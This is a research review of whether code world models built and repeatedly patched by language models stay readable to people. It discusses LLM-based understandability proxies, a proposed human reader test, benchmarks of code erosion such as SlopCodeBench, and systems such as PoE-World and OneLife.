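A language model could take the reader's place, which would make it cheap to test every version of a program. Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, examined whether models and people find the same code understandable. They used Scalabrino's methods and readers, and counted a method as understood if the reader answered at least half the questions correctly. For nine language models, the most recent being GPT-4o and others of roughly that generation, they tried four measures of understanding:

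- The model answers the same multiple-choice questions as the people did.
- It writes many summaries of the method, and the measure is how well these agree with one another.
- A stronger model writes a reference summary, and the measure is how close the first model's summaries come to it.
- A stronger model judges directly whether the summaries are correct.

Rong and colleagues report partial to moderate agreement with people, based on F1. This score combines how many of the methods a model marks as understandable were understood with how many of the understood methods it marks as understandable. The best F1 was 72.7%, but several models scored 72.6% under the third measure just by marking every method as understandable. A better check is the AUC, the chance that a measure ranks an understood method above one that was not understood. Guessing gives 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.38 to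 0.59.

They also conclude that the models agree most closely with professional developers, with an F1 of about 86%, compared with about 60% for undergraduates. But professionals understood more of the code. Marking everything as understandable gives an F1 of 86.4% for professionals and 59.2% for undergraduates, so most of the gap comes from how much each group understood, not from the models' judgements. The AUC for professionals is better evidence. It reached between 0.59 and 0.71 under the third measure with the most favourable cut-off for each model. That suggests some real agreement, though the result is based on 13 professionals and on cut-offs chosen using the same data.

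Asking a newer model for a rating does not clearly solve the problem. He and colleagues compared several with the students' median rating:

| Rater | Agreement with the median rating |
|---|---|
| One student, against the other eight | 0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 |
| SE-Jury (several judgments combined) | 0.46 |
| CodeVisionary (several agents that negotiate a score) | 0.52 |

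The last two both ran on the small model GPT-5.4-mini and did about as well as a student. Combining judgments may therefore matter more than using a stronger model, though He and colleagues found no such advantage when they used the same methods to judge summaries of code or descriptions of changes.

Krippendorff's alpha also penalises a judge for being consistently more generous than the students, even if both rank the methods the same way. Wang and Barr compared only the rankings, and GPT-6.1 Sol did better on that measure, with an average correlation of 0.54 across their six collections. But the correlation ranged from 0.21 on Buse and Weimer's ratings to 0.76 on another collection, and Posnett's three-feature model averaged 0.53. In one case GPT-6.1 Sol pointed out a vague name, unexplained values and an overlong line, but still gave the code 18 out of 20. The human raters had put that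 code in the least readable sixth of its collection.

Language models are much better at comparing two versions of the same program. Wang and Barr took 200 classes from well-maintained projects and damaged them in 13 ways, such as removing comments, garbling names or inserting irrelevant code. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the damaged version a lower score in 95.5% of cases for Java and 92.7% for Python. For Java code with garbled names, it did so in 99% of cases, compared with only 33% for Posnett's model. However, these defects were obvious, and adding one more special case to a world model is a much smaller change.

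The closest work to code world models is *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023), which studies programs that choose an agent's moves in MicroRTS, a strategy game. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in plain English, without going through it line by line, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation. The score is how similarly the original and the rebuilt program behave. It fell as Bashir and colleagues added more useless lines to the programs, as it should. But they did not compare the score with human readers, and they warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than the people who would read the programs. Similarly, a language model can probably explain a world model of Sokoban from memory even if the code is hard to read.

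A language model may also give higher ratings to code written the way it would write it. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 repeatedly rewrite 230 pieces of Java code to make them more readable. It made large changes at first and then settled on a stable version. If a language model rated a world model it had written, a high score might only mean that the code was in the form that language model tends to produce. On present evidence, a language model can flag a version that has become clearly worse, but a high rating from it does not show that people will understand the program.

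### A reader test for code world models

No published study appears to have tested people on a code world model after they read it. A few studies come close. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan and colleagues had people correct planning rules, but translated the rules into English first because not every user can read PDDL. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) showed people diagrams of programs that a system had built from their own demonstrations. Five of the 20 participants said the diagrams became hard to interpret as they grew, often because of redundant parts.

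Researchers already test the readability of policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. They call a policy simulatable if a person can use it to work out what the agent will do in a given state. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) replaces human readers with computed proxies because studies with people are expensive. *ReShap* (2026) describes a test in which people see a state from an Atari game and a readable policy, then infer the agent's action. The same kind of test would suit a world model, with the reader given a state and an action and asked to predict the next state.

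A study of code world models could use four games and four versions of the program for each game: the first version that runs, one from halfway through refinement, the final one, and a clean rewrite of the final one by an experienced programmer. Later versions usually contain more rules, so they might be harder to read even if every patch were tidy. Comparing the final version with the rewrite, which must make exactly the same predictions, would control for this.

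The participants would be professional Python programmers who can read the code but not run it. Each would read one program per game and see each kind of version once. About 90 people should be enough. In Scalabrino's data, the share of correct answers had a variance of 0.12 across the methods one person read. With the same variance, 90 participants would give a slightly better than 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point difference between two versions.

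For each program, participants would answer about a dozen questions of the form "in this state, after this action, what does the program predict?" None of the states should appear in the recorded transitions. Some should involve rarely triggered rules, because *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* found that accuracy tests can miss errors in them. Others should involve rules that contradict common sense, such as a yellow ball opening a yellow door. A few questions should cover a whole rule, for example which objects can open a door, because a reader can trace a single case without understanding the rule.

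Participants would also state their confidence before answering. They should not see a complexity score or learn which version they have, because *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) reports that showing people a comprehensibility score influences how they understand the code. A separate group would answer the same questions using only an English description of the game, to show how much people can guess from knowing how doors and keys normally work.

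The most important comparison is between the final version and its clean rewrite. If readers make more mistakes with the final version, or need much longer to do equally well, refinement has made the program harder to read than its rules require. If they do equally well with both but worse than with the first version, the likely cause is the larger number of rules. If people who read the code do no better than people who had only the description, the program is not readable in the way that checking it requires, however clear it looks.

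## What does repeated patching do to the text?

A patched program can read very differently from a clean rewrite that makes the same predictions. A failed prediction concerns one situation, so the quickest fix is to add a branch for that situation to the function that made the prediction, usually the transition function. After enough fixes, that function can contain a long list of cases but no statement of the rule behind them.

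### Three patches to the door-and-key program

Suppose a new level of the door-and-key game has ice, and `state["ice"]` lists the icy squares. An agent that steps onto ice keeps sliding in the same direction until it leaves the ice or something blocks it, and it picks up any key on its way. The program has no rule for ice, so it predicts that the agent stops on the first icy square. The patches below, like the program, are made-up examples.

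The first failed prediction comes from a single square of ice, where the agent ends up one square further on than predicted. The language model adds two lines near the end of the function and leaves everything above them as it was:

```python
    if target not in state["walls"] and not locked:
        next_state["agent"] = target
        if target == state["key"]:
            next_state["has_key"] = True
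        if target in state["ice"]:            # slide one square further
            next_state["agent"] = (x + 2 * dx, y + 2 * dy)
    return next_state
```

Next, the agent slides towards the locked door without the key. The program puts it on the door's square, but in the recorded transition it stops on the ice. The second patch changes only the part about ice:

```python
        if target in state["ice"]:            # slide one square further
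            beyond = (x + 2 * dx, y + 2 * dy)
            if beyond != state["door"] or state["has_key"]:
                next_state["agent"] = beyond
```

Then the agent crosses two squares of ice in a row and ends up three squares from where it started. After the third patch, the whole function looks like this:

```python
def transition(state, action):
    next_state = dict(state)                  # start from a copy
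    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    x, y = state["agent"]
    target = (x + dx, y + dy)
    locked = target == state["door"] and not state["has_key"]
    if target not in state["walls"] and not locked:
        next_state["agent"] = target
        if target == state["key"]:
            next_state["has_key"] = True
        if target in state["ice"]:            # slide one square further
            beyond = (x + 2 * dx, y + 2 * dy)
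            if beyond != state["door"] or state["has_key"]:
                next_state["agent"] = beyond
                if beyond in state["ice"]:    # longer stretch of ice
                    next_state["agent"] = (x + 3 * dx, y + 3 * dy)
    return next_state
```

Each patch is easy to follow and corrects the failure that prompted it, but the function as a whole is harder to follow. The rule that a locked door blocks the agent now appears in two forms, and a reader must work out that `not locked` and `beyond != state["door"] or state["has_key"]` make the same check on different squares. The agent moves one, two or three squares, but no line contains the rule that it slides until something stops it. On three squares of ice, the program would leave the agent standing on the last one. It would also let the agent slide into a wall.

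A rewrite can state the rule directly:

```python
def is_blocked(square, state):
    locked = square == state["door"] and not state["has_key"]
    return locked or square in state["walls"]

def transition(state, action):
    next_state = dict(state)
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    x, y = state["agent"]
    while not is_blocked((x + dx, y + dy), next_state):
        x, y = x + dx, y + dy
        next_state["agent"] = (x, y)
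        if (x, y) == state["key"]:
            next_state["has_key"] = True
        if (x, y) not in state["ice"]:
            break                             # off the ice, so stop
    return next_state
```

This version handles walls, keys and ice of any length, and is shorter than the patched one. Cyclomatic complexity in the table includes each `and` and `or`.

| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
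|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| After the first patch | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| After the second patch | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| After the third patch | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Rewrite (two functions) | 15 | 4 and 3 | 7 |

Every patch adds two lines, but later patches add more to cognitive complexity because they are nested more deeply inside other conditions. A strong language model might well write the loop at the first or second failure. In WorldCoder, GPT-4 once replaced two separate checks with one general rule, although the score didn't reward this. But the tests don't require the loop, since every patched version fits all the transitions recorded up to that point.

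Programmers had this problem long before language models. Starting in the 1970s, Meir Lehman studied how large programs change, and one of his laws is that a program in use grows more complex as people change it, unless someone works to prevent that. David Parnas described the same decline in a 1994 lecture on software aging. He blamed part of it on "ignorant surgery", meaning changes by people who don't understand the original design. After enough of these changes, nobody understands the program, including its designers. A language model that receives a program in a fresh prompt, with one failed test and no history, is in much the same position as the people Parnas described.

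### SlopCodeBench

The most detailed measurements of this decline in AI-written code come from ordinary software. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents, which are language models that work over many steps with files and a command line. The agents build programs and then extend them repeatedly. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but not its earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and three more languages.

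The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code, and it never sees the tests. An agent that writes rules for Python into every part of its first version has to deal with the consequences at the second checkpoint.

To measure how the code changes, Orlanski and colleagues give each function a mass that depends on its cyclomatic complexity (CC) and its number of source lines (SLOC):

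mass = CC × √SLOC

Structural erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have two functions. The first has a complexity of 12 and 49 lines, so its mass is 12 × √49 = 84. The second has a complexity of 3 and 9 lines, so its mass is 3 × √9 = 9. Only the first has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 84/93, or 0.90. If the agent split the first function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion would fall to 0, although the program would still make the same decisions.

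Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Some patterns catch real padding, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Others are closer to matters of taste, such as a rule on the benchmark's website that flags `a < b and b < c` because Python allows `a < b < c`.

The agents ran on 15 models, and none completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoint in 77% of runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of very complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

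The worst example that Orlanski and colleagues print comes from a command-line tool that Claude Opus 4.7 extended over eight checkpoints. Its `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard library to read the options the user types. The last version reads seven options by hand, with two branches for each, and the seven pairs are nearly identical. One helper function could have replaced them all. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski attributes such functions to a habit of copying and pasting code instead of refactoring it (reorganising it without changing what it does).

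The patches also tend to be long. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) had two language models judge why some patches that solved their task were longer than the human solution. The models found wordy code in about 60% of these patches, changes beyond the task in 50–65%, and unnecessary defensive checks in 20–30%. Training may contribute. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, notes that some common forms of reinforcement learning favour longer answers, although nobody has tested whether this also makes code wordier.

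### Comparison with human code

Human-written code also declines. Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects and to up to 30 randomly sampled past versions of each.

| | Coding agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
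| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The difference in verbosity is convincing, since only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the average agent program. The difference in how fast verbosity grew is less convincing, because a step for agents is a checkpoint that adds a whole feature, while a step for human projects is the gap between two sampled versions, which might contain very little work or several years of it. Verbosity rose almost as often in human projects as in agent programs, so the agents differ mainly in how much redundant code they write.

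Erosion also predicted results at the next checkpoint poorly. Its correlation was −0.02 with the share of tests passed and 0.17 with the checkpoint's cost. The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. Orlanski and colleagues tested agents extending the code, not human readers.

### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tried to get better code from three models by using two longer prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt forbids "god functions", which do too much, and warns against heavy nesting, long chains of conditions and "extra comments that a human wouldn't add". The "plan-first" prompt instructs the agent to plan, write a simple solution and then refactor it.

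| Model | Erosion with the basic prompt | With plan-first | With anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project. But the prompts mostly reduced the initial erosion, and the code still got worse from there. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that was better at the end than at the start. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%, and with the anti-slop prompt the share of fully correct checkpoints fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

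Newer models have improved on verbosity much more than on erosion. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page includes several from the second half of 2026:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | High | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | Medium | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 0.35 |
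| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 |

At its highest setting, GPT 6 Astra wrote code that was less redundant than the average human project's, but the code's complexity was still far more concentrated. More reasoning effort seems to improve both measures. However, these results are averages over all checkpoints, so they don't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse as it grows.

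Agents keep erosion low if they receive specific feedback throughout their work. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four recent models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. Whenever an agent changed its code, a tool gave it a list of the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and instructions to bring them under that limit. Other agents received the same instructions equally often, but without the measurements. With the measurements, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. Without them, it ended at 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. For Claude Haiku 5.5 it ended at only 0.05, because the instructions alone had removed most of the erosion.

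None of the four models did detectably worse on the hidden tests, though a joint analysis could not rule out a small loss. So the decline that Orlanski and colleagues observed is avoidable. But the agents avoided it largely by splitting functions, which lowers erosion whether or not the logic becomes simpler. Chapados and colleagues checked this by merging every function used in only one place back into the function that called it. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained. Total branching did fall by 14–21%, so the code also became somewhat simpler.

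### Does this carry over to world models?

Code world models are shorter than the SlopCodeBench programs, so poor organization does less harm in them. The `main` function that reached 240 lines is more than twice as long as any complete program that Dainese and colleagues generated.

Structural erosion is also a crude measure for such short programs. In the door-and-key program, one function contains all the logic. After three patches, its complexity is 9 and erosion is 0. A fourth patch to stop the sliding agent at walls would raise the complexity to 10. A fifth to let the agent pick up a key two squares away would raise it to 11, and erosion would jump from 0 to 1. For a world model, the complexity of the transition function and the number of lines would be more informative.

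World models also get more of their structure in advance. Orlanski and colleagues left the design open to see how early decisions affect later work. Lehrach and colleagues instead require every program to follow OpenSpiel, a standard interface that fixes which functions a game program contains. This prevents the worst mistakes in overall design. There is also some evidence from ordinary software that existing structure matters. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) compared two architectures and found that the effect of prompt wording on an agent's code depended on which architecture the agent was changing. But an interface doesn't determine what happens inside the transition function, which will contain most of the branches because most of a game's rules belong there.

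Another difference is that SlopCodeBench hides its tests, while a language model that repairs a world model is shown the transition it got wrong. This could help, because a system that can rerun all the recorded transitions can replace three branches with one rule and check at once whether anything broke. It could also do harm, because a language model given the exact state and the expected answer can write a branch for just that state. The number of failures in the prompt may matter, since a common rule should be easier to recognise from several examples than from one. WorldCoder's prompt contains one failure, while *PatchWorld* (2026), which also repairs world models from failed predictions, includes up to 16.

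Tree search can undo bloat by returning to an earlier version of the program, but it does this when refinement keeps failing, so bloat that doesn't affect predictions won't trigger it. *PatchWorld* makes cleanup even harder because it accepts a new program only if the score on the recorded transitions strictly improves. It would therefore reject a clean rewrite that makes exactly the same predictions. *VisualPatchWorld* has the language model propose three revisions in each round and keeps the best of these and the current program, also without testing for clarity. SlopCodeBench's agents get no score while they work, so no acceptance rule stops them from tidying up the code.

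How long the patching goes on depends on the system. If the recorded transitions are fixed in advance, the repairs end once the program fits them. Even if that takes many calls to the language model, the final program may have gone through far fewer revisions, because a tree search abandons many of its branches. An agent that keeps exploring may have to keep patching, because every new level can contradict the program, as in the ice example, and the agent has to build on its earlier code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that tests in which agents start from human code overstate how well agents handle code they wrote themselves. The language model writes almost all of a code world model, so this finding is a reason to expect long-running agents to have trouble maintaining one.

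A world model for a small game with a fixed set of recorded transitions will probably stay short enough to read. Special cases are a bigger risk in a program that grows with its agent's experience, particularly if the system accepts changes based only on accuracy.

### Direct evidence

*OPINE-World* comes closest to measuring what patches do to a world model. It reports the number of lines a revision changes, excluding comments and blank lines, and the share of the program they make up. One experiment altered a single mechanic of a game and repeated the repair ten times under each condition. The language model could correct the mechanic without rewriting much of the program, and the repaired program made better predictions on unseen transitions. A small patch can therefore express a rule that holds beyond the recorded case. But these results cover individual repairs, and the door-and-key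 example shows that small repairs can add up to a confusing function.

*PatchWorld* prints a similar case from a maze game, in which one failed prediction led to a small change in how the program recognises the end of an episode and left the code that handles walls unchanged. By contrast, WorldCoder's program for AlfWorld has three functions that all open the same things. SlopCodeBench counts this kind of duplication as verbosity, but one printed program is not enough to show how common it is.

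Some builders of these systems clearly expect special cases to accumulate. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules over several levels. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a world model for each game and is repeatedly asked to replace special cases with shared rules. A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), describes a safeguard against one kind of special case. If the agent can't explain some detail on the screen, it may override the program's picture of the game at that point. Every override triggers a warning, and the instructions call these overrides "modeling debt". A person reading the program can therefore find these exceptions easily, unlike a branch such as the one for a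 longer stretch of ice.

The follow-up also cites an analysis of 160 records of agents playing these games. In some records, the agent noticed what an action did in one place but never formed a correct general rule from it. Those agents may not have maintained a world model in code, but an agent that understands a game piecemeal would presumably write piecemeal code.

No published study appears to report how long or complex a code world model is after each round of refinement, or to count its special-case branches. Lehrach and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of calls to the language model, and Rodionov reports scores, actions and token use.

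The first of these gaps would take fairly little work to fill. Rodionov has released the files from all 400 playthroughs in the follow-up's main study, and in 300 of them the agent had to maintain an executable world model. Where the files preserve earlier versions of the program, one could compute its length and the complexity of its transition function after every level. Comparing a sample of the final programs with clean rewrites, like those in the reader test described earlier, would separate the effect of patching from the growth that new rules require.

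## How large do the programs get, and does dividing them into small parts help?

The code world models described so far are short, largely because their environments are simple. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, took on two Atari video games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and their model of Montezuma's Revenge is by far the longest program in this table:

| System | Environment | Lines of code |
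|---|---|---|
| GIF-MCTS | Control tasks such as CartPole | 33 to 94 |
| WorldCoder | One grid level with doors and keys | About 100 |
| WorldCoder | AlfWorld | More than 250 |
| WorldCoder | Montezuma's Revenge | Fewer than 100 |
| PoE-World | Montezuma's Revenge | More than 4,000 |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, because Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran both systems on the same game, Montezuma's Revenge. The player climbs ladders and jumps over a skull to reach a key. WorldCoder's program does not tie the player to platforms or ladders, so it predicts that the player can fly around the map. It also predicts that the player can fire bullets, which do not exist in the game. The language model may have added bullets because the action that makes the player jump is named `FIRE`.

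Here the short program was the wrong one, and it was short partly because it left out most of the game. Comparing line counts therefore reveals little about readability unless the programs make the same predictions. Still, anyone who knows the game could read 100 lines in a few minutes and notice that none of them restricts where the player can go. A reader has to go through all of a 4,000-line program to establish that a rule is missing.

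### How PoE-World builds its model

PoE-World stands for "product of programmatic experts". A programmatic expert is a small program that predicts one aspect of the next state, such as the player's horizontal velocity. The system starts with a recording of less than a minute of play, in which an object detector has turned every frame into a list of objects with positions and velocities. It then works as follows:

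1. **Writing the experts.** GPT-4o receives a few transitions, with the changes to one type of object, and suggests causes in English, for example that a player touching a ladder gets a vertical velocity of −4. It then turns each cause into a short Python function. The system does this with ten sets of prompts, each for a different kind of cause, such as how objects move by themselves or what happens when they touch.
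2. **Turning them into probabilities.** If a function sets a velocity to −2, the system gives −2 a high probability and every other velocity a low one. If the function's condition doesn't hold, all velocities get the same probability, so the expert has no influence.
3. **Combining them.** The system raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results.
4. **Fitting the weights.** An optimiser looks for the weights that make the recorded transitions most probable, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.
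5. **Removing experts.** The system deletes every expert with a weight below 0.01.
6. **Adding hard constraints.** GPT-4o also writes conditions that a possible state should meet, for example that the player's feet line up with the top of a platform. The model rules out any next state that meets none of them.

The system repeats the synthesis, fitting and removal whenever the agent records new transitions.

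The formula for the third step is

p(o | h) = (1/Z) · p₁(o | h)^θ₁ · p₂(o | h)^θ₂ · … · pₙ(o | h)^θₙ,

where o is the next observation, h is the history of observations and actions, pᵢ is the probability from expert i, θᵢ is its weight, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An expert with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1 and changes nothing. The larger the weight, the more the expert's preferred value stands out. The system applies the formula to each attribute separately, treating the attributes as independent once the history is known.

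The hard constraints make the model look much stricter than it is if they are read without the code that joins them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues print four for Montezuma's Revenge, which concern ropes, conveyor belts, platforms and ladders. The comment above one of them states that the player's feet "must align with the top of the platform". But the system joins the constraints with "or", so a state can break that one and still be possible if it satisfies another. The system uses "or" because states in the actual game can break individual constraints, as when the player's body overlaps the platform while climbing down a ladder.

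### What the longer program gets right

PoE-World predicted Montezuma's Revenge better than WorldCoder, both in the original game and in an altered version with more ladders and skulls in a new layout:

| Share predicted correctly in Montezuma's Revenge | WorldCoder | PoE-World |
|---|---|---|
| Whole next observation, random frames | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Single attributes of moving objects, demonstration | 0.75 | 0.93 |
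| Single attributes, random frames | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Single attributes, random frames of the altered version | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Even the longer program predicted the whole next observation correctly in fewer than a third of random frames. In Pong, the two systems did about equally well on random frames, but that test hardly measures anything because a player who moves at random rarely hits the ball.

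With this model, a planner collected the key in five of nine tries in the original game and four of nine in the altered version. No other method that Piriyakulkij and colleagues tried scored a point, including the neural method PPO after 20 million steps. Without the hard constraints, the planner succeeded in only two of nine tries in each version, although the share of correct observations in the original game fell only from 0.31 to 0.30. A few short functions may therefore matter far more for planning than for accuracy, though nine tries are too few to be sure. In Pong, the agent lost by 12 points on average with PoE-World's model and by 17 with WorldCoder's, while PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps.

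The experts start from lists of objects produced by OCAtari, a detector that works out the objects' positions from the game's memory, and then corrected by hand. The detector was unreliable, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested only two games because each one needed its own corrections. If the detector put a ladder in the wrong place, the prediction would be wrong even if every expert about ladders were right, and reading the Python would not reveal the cause.

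In the comparison with WorldCoder, both systems could spend up to $20 on language model calls per run, and both used the same planner. But unlike WorldCoder, PoE-World has many programs instead of one, predicts probabilities, and uses ten sets of prompts that specify what kinds of causes the language model should look for, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the program. Piriyakulkij and colleagues believe that writing a single program is intractable "even for Atari". However, they built PoE-World on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and a current coding agent might write a much better single program.

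### The same code with different weights

An expert is usually easy to read, but the experts' text does not determine what the model predicts. In the constructed example below, the player walks left along a platform and touches a wall.

```python
def walk_left(player, action):
    if action == "left" and player.touches("platform"):
        player.velocity_x = -2

def stop_at_wall(player, action):
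    if player.touches("wall"):
        player.velocity_x = 0
```

Both conditions hold, so both experts apply. Suppose the only possible velocities are −2 and 0. The walking expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the wall expert gives them 0.3 and 0.7.

| Weight of `walk_left` | Weight of `stop_at_wall` | Product for −2 | Product for 0 | Probability of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9² × √0.3 = 0.444 | 0.1² × √0.7 = 0.008 | 0.98 |
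| 0.5 | 2 | √0.9 × 0.3² = 0.085 | √0.1 × 0.7² = 0.155 | 0.36 |

The Python is the same with both pairs of weights, but the model gives a probability close to 1 that the player keeps walking into the wall with the first pair, and predicts that the player stops with the second. A reader who sees a function called `stop_at_wall` will assume that walls stop the player, which is not what the model predicts with the first pair.

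In a single program, the order of the statements would determine the velocity. If the line for the wall came last, a reader could see that it overwrites the velocity of −2. Printing each weight next to its function would help a reader of these two experts, but to work out one velocity in a full model, a reader has to find every expert that can set it, check which conditions hold, look up the weights and multiply. Each expert also has only one weight for the whole game, so transitions recorded in one place can change what the model predicts in another.

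### Is it worth dividing the program?

The best argument for division is that people can check the parts separately. One expert that Piriyakulkij and colleagues print sets the player's horizontal velocity to −1 when the player does nothing on a conveyor belt. A reader can test it using only the recorded transitions in which the player stood on a conveyor belt and did nothing. If the expert is wrong, the reader can delete or replace it and refit the weights. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that WorldCoder's program kept its imaginary bullets because WorldCoder has no comparable way to reduce the influence of one faulty part.

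The experts are also independent by design. Each one reads the history of the game directly instead of relying on variables that all the experts share. If a new expert depends on how long the player has been falling, it computes that from the history, and the other experts don't have to change. In a program with shared variables, adding one for the time spent falling could require changes in many places.

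The main problem is the number of experts. The three printed examples are about ten lines each, and at that length 4,000 lines would hold around 400 experts. The prompt prescribes the same name, `alter_player_objects`, for all three, so a reader can't use the names to find the expert for ladders. The functions also repeat the same steps. Each one fetches the player and another kind of object, loops over both and tests whether they touch. Apart from variable names, they differ only in the action, the other object, the amount of contact required and the resulting velocity. A table with one row per expert could hold the same information in a tenth of the space.

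Complexity measures would not detect this problem. Each of the three experts has a cyclomatic complexity of 5, and if the rest are similar, the structural erosion of the whole model is 0.

The experts are also less separate than their code suggests. The optimiser fits all the weights together, so deleting one expert can change the best weights for the others. After the agent records new transitions, refitting the weights can change the predictions even if every line of Python stays the same. Removing experts with low weights shortens the code, but the threshold of 0.01 is low enough to keep experts that hardly matter. For example, an expert with a weight of 0.02 that gives two velocities probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 changes the odds between them by less than 5%, but a reader still has to read its ten lines.

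Dividing the program into small parts therefore makes it easier to check whether a given rule fits the recorded transitions, but harder to work out what the model predicts in a given state. Anyone checking the model needs to do both. Other systems try to keep the parts while reducing how much a reader has to combine.

### Laws that state when they apply

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar weighted product with narrower parts. Its system, OneLife, models Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. Each part is a *law*, a Python class with a precondition, as in the planning language PDDL, and an effect that sets only a few attributes of the next state. The law for mining stone applies if the player uses the "Do" action on stone and has a pickaxe. Its effect adds one stone to the inventory and turns the mined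 square into grass.

To predict an attribute, OneLife multiplies the predictions of only the laws that set that attribute and whose preconditions hold. This makes the program easier to read, because a reader who wants to know how mining works can skip the laws about zombies, and a reader checking a particular state can stop reading a law once its precondition fails.

OneLife learns from a single game, which lasts about 400 steps on average. A language model writes laws for the changes it is shown, so many of the laws are wrong, and the weights have to suppress them. Khan and colleagues tested whether the world model could pick out the true next state among 7 to 11 candidates, the rest of which broke the rules of the game. They also counted the edits needed to turn a predicted state into the true one.

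| Model | True state ranked first | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, with PoE-World's way of fitting weights | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, without fitted weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

WorldCoder's result is weak evidence about division, since WorldCoder assumes that an action always has the same outcome and zombies in Crafter move partly at random. The model without fitted weights (fourth row) is the most relevant to readability. It ranked the true state first about 30% less often than the model with them, but its predicted states were just as close to the truth. It also did better on both measures than the same laws fitted with PoE-World's method. So the fitted weights, which make such a model hard to read, may be less necessary than they seem, at least in this game. But none of these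 models is accurate enough to settle the question, since the best one ranked the true state first in fewer than one case in five.

A precondition helps a reader only if it is specific. Khan and colleagues print two laws about skeletons. Under one, a skeleton may stay where it is or move one square in either direction, while under the other it stays where it is. Both preconditions return `True`, so the laws always apply together and contradict each other, and only the weights show how often the model predicts that a skeleton will move. A comment in the second law limits it to skeletons that "aren't otherwise engaged", but the code doesn't check this. A reader who trusted the comment would think that the two laws cover different situations.

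### A short outline above the code

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) divides the model by level of detail. Its system, TheoryCoder, has abstract actions in PDDL at the upper level and a Python transition function at the lower level. For Sokoban, the only abstract action is to push a box into a hole without leaving any box stuck. One planner chooses a sequence of abstract actions, and a second runs the Python function to find the moves for each action. The researchers wrote the upper level by hand, along with the Python tests that connect the two levels, such as whether a box is in a hole. GPT-4o wrote only the transition function.

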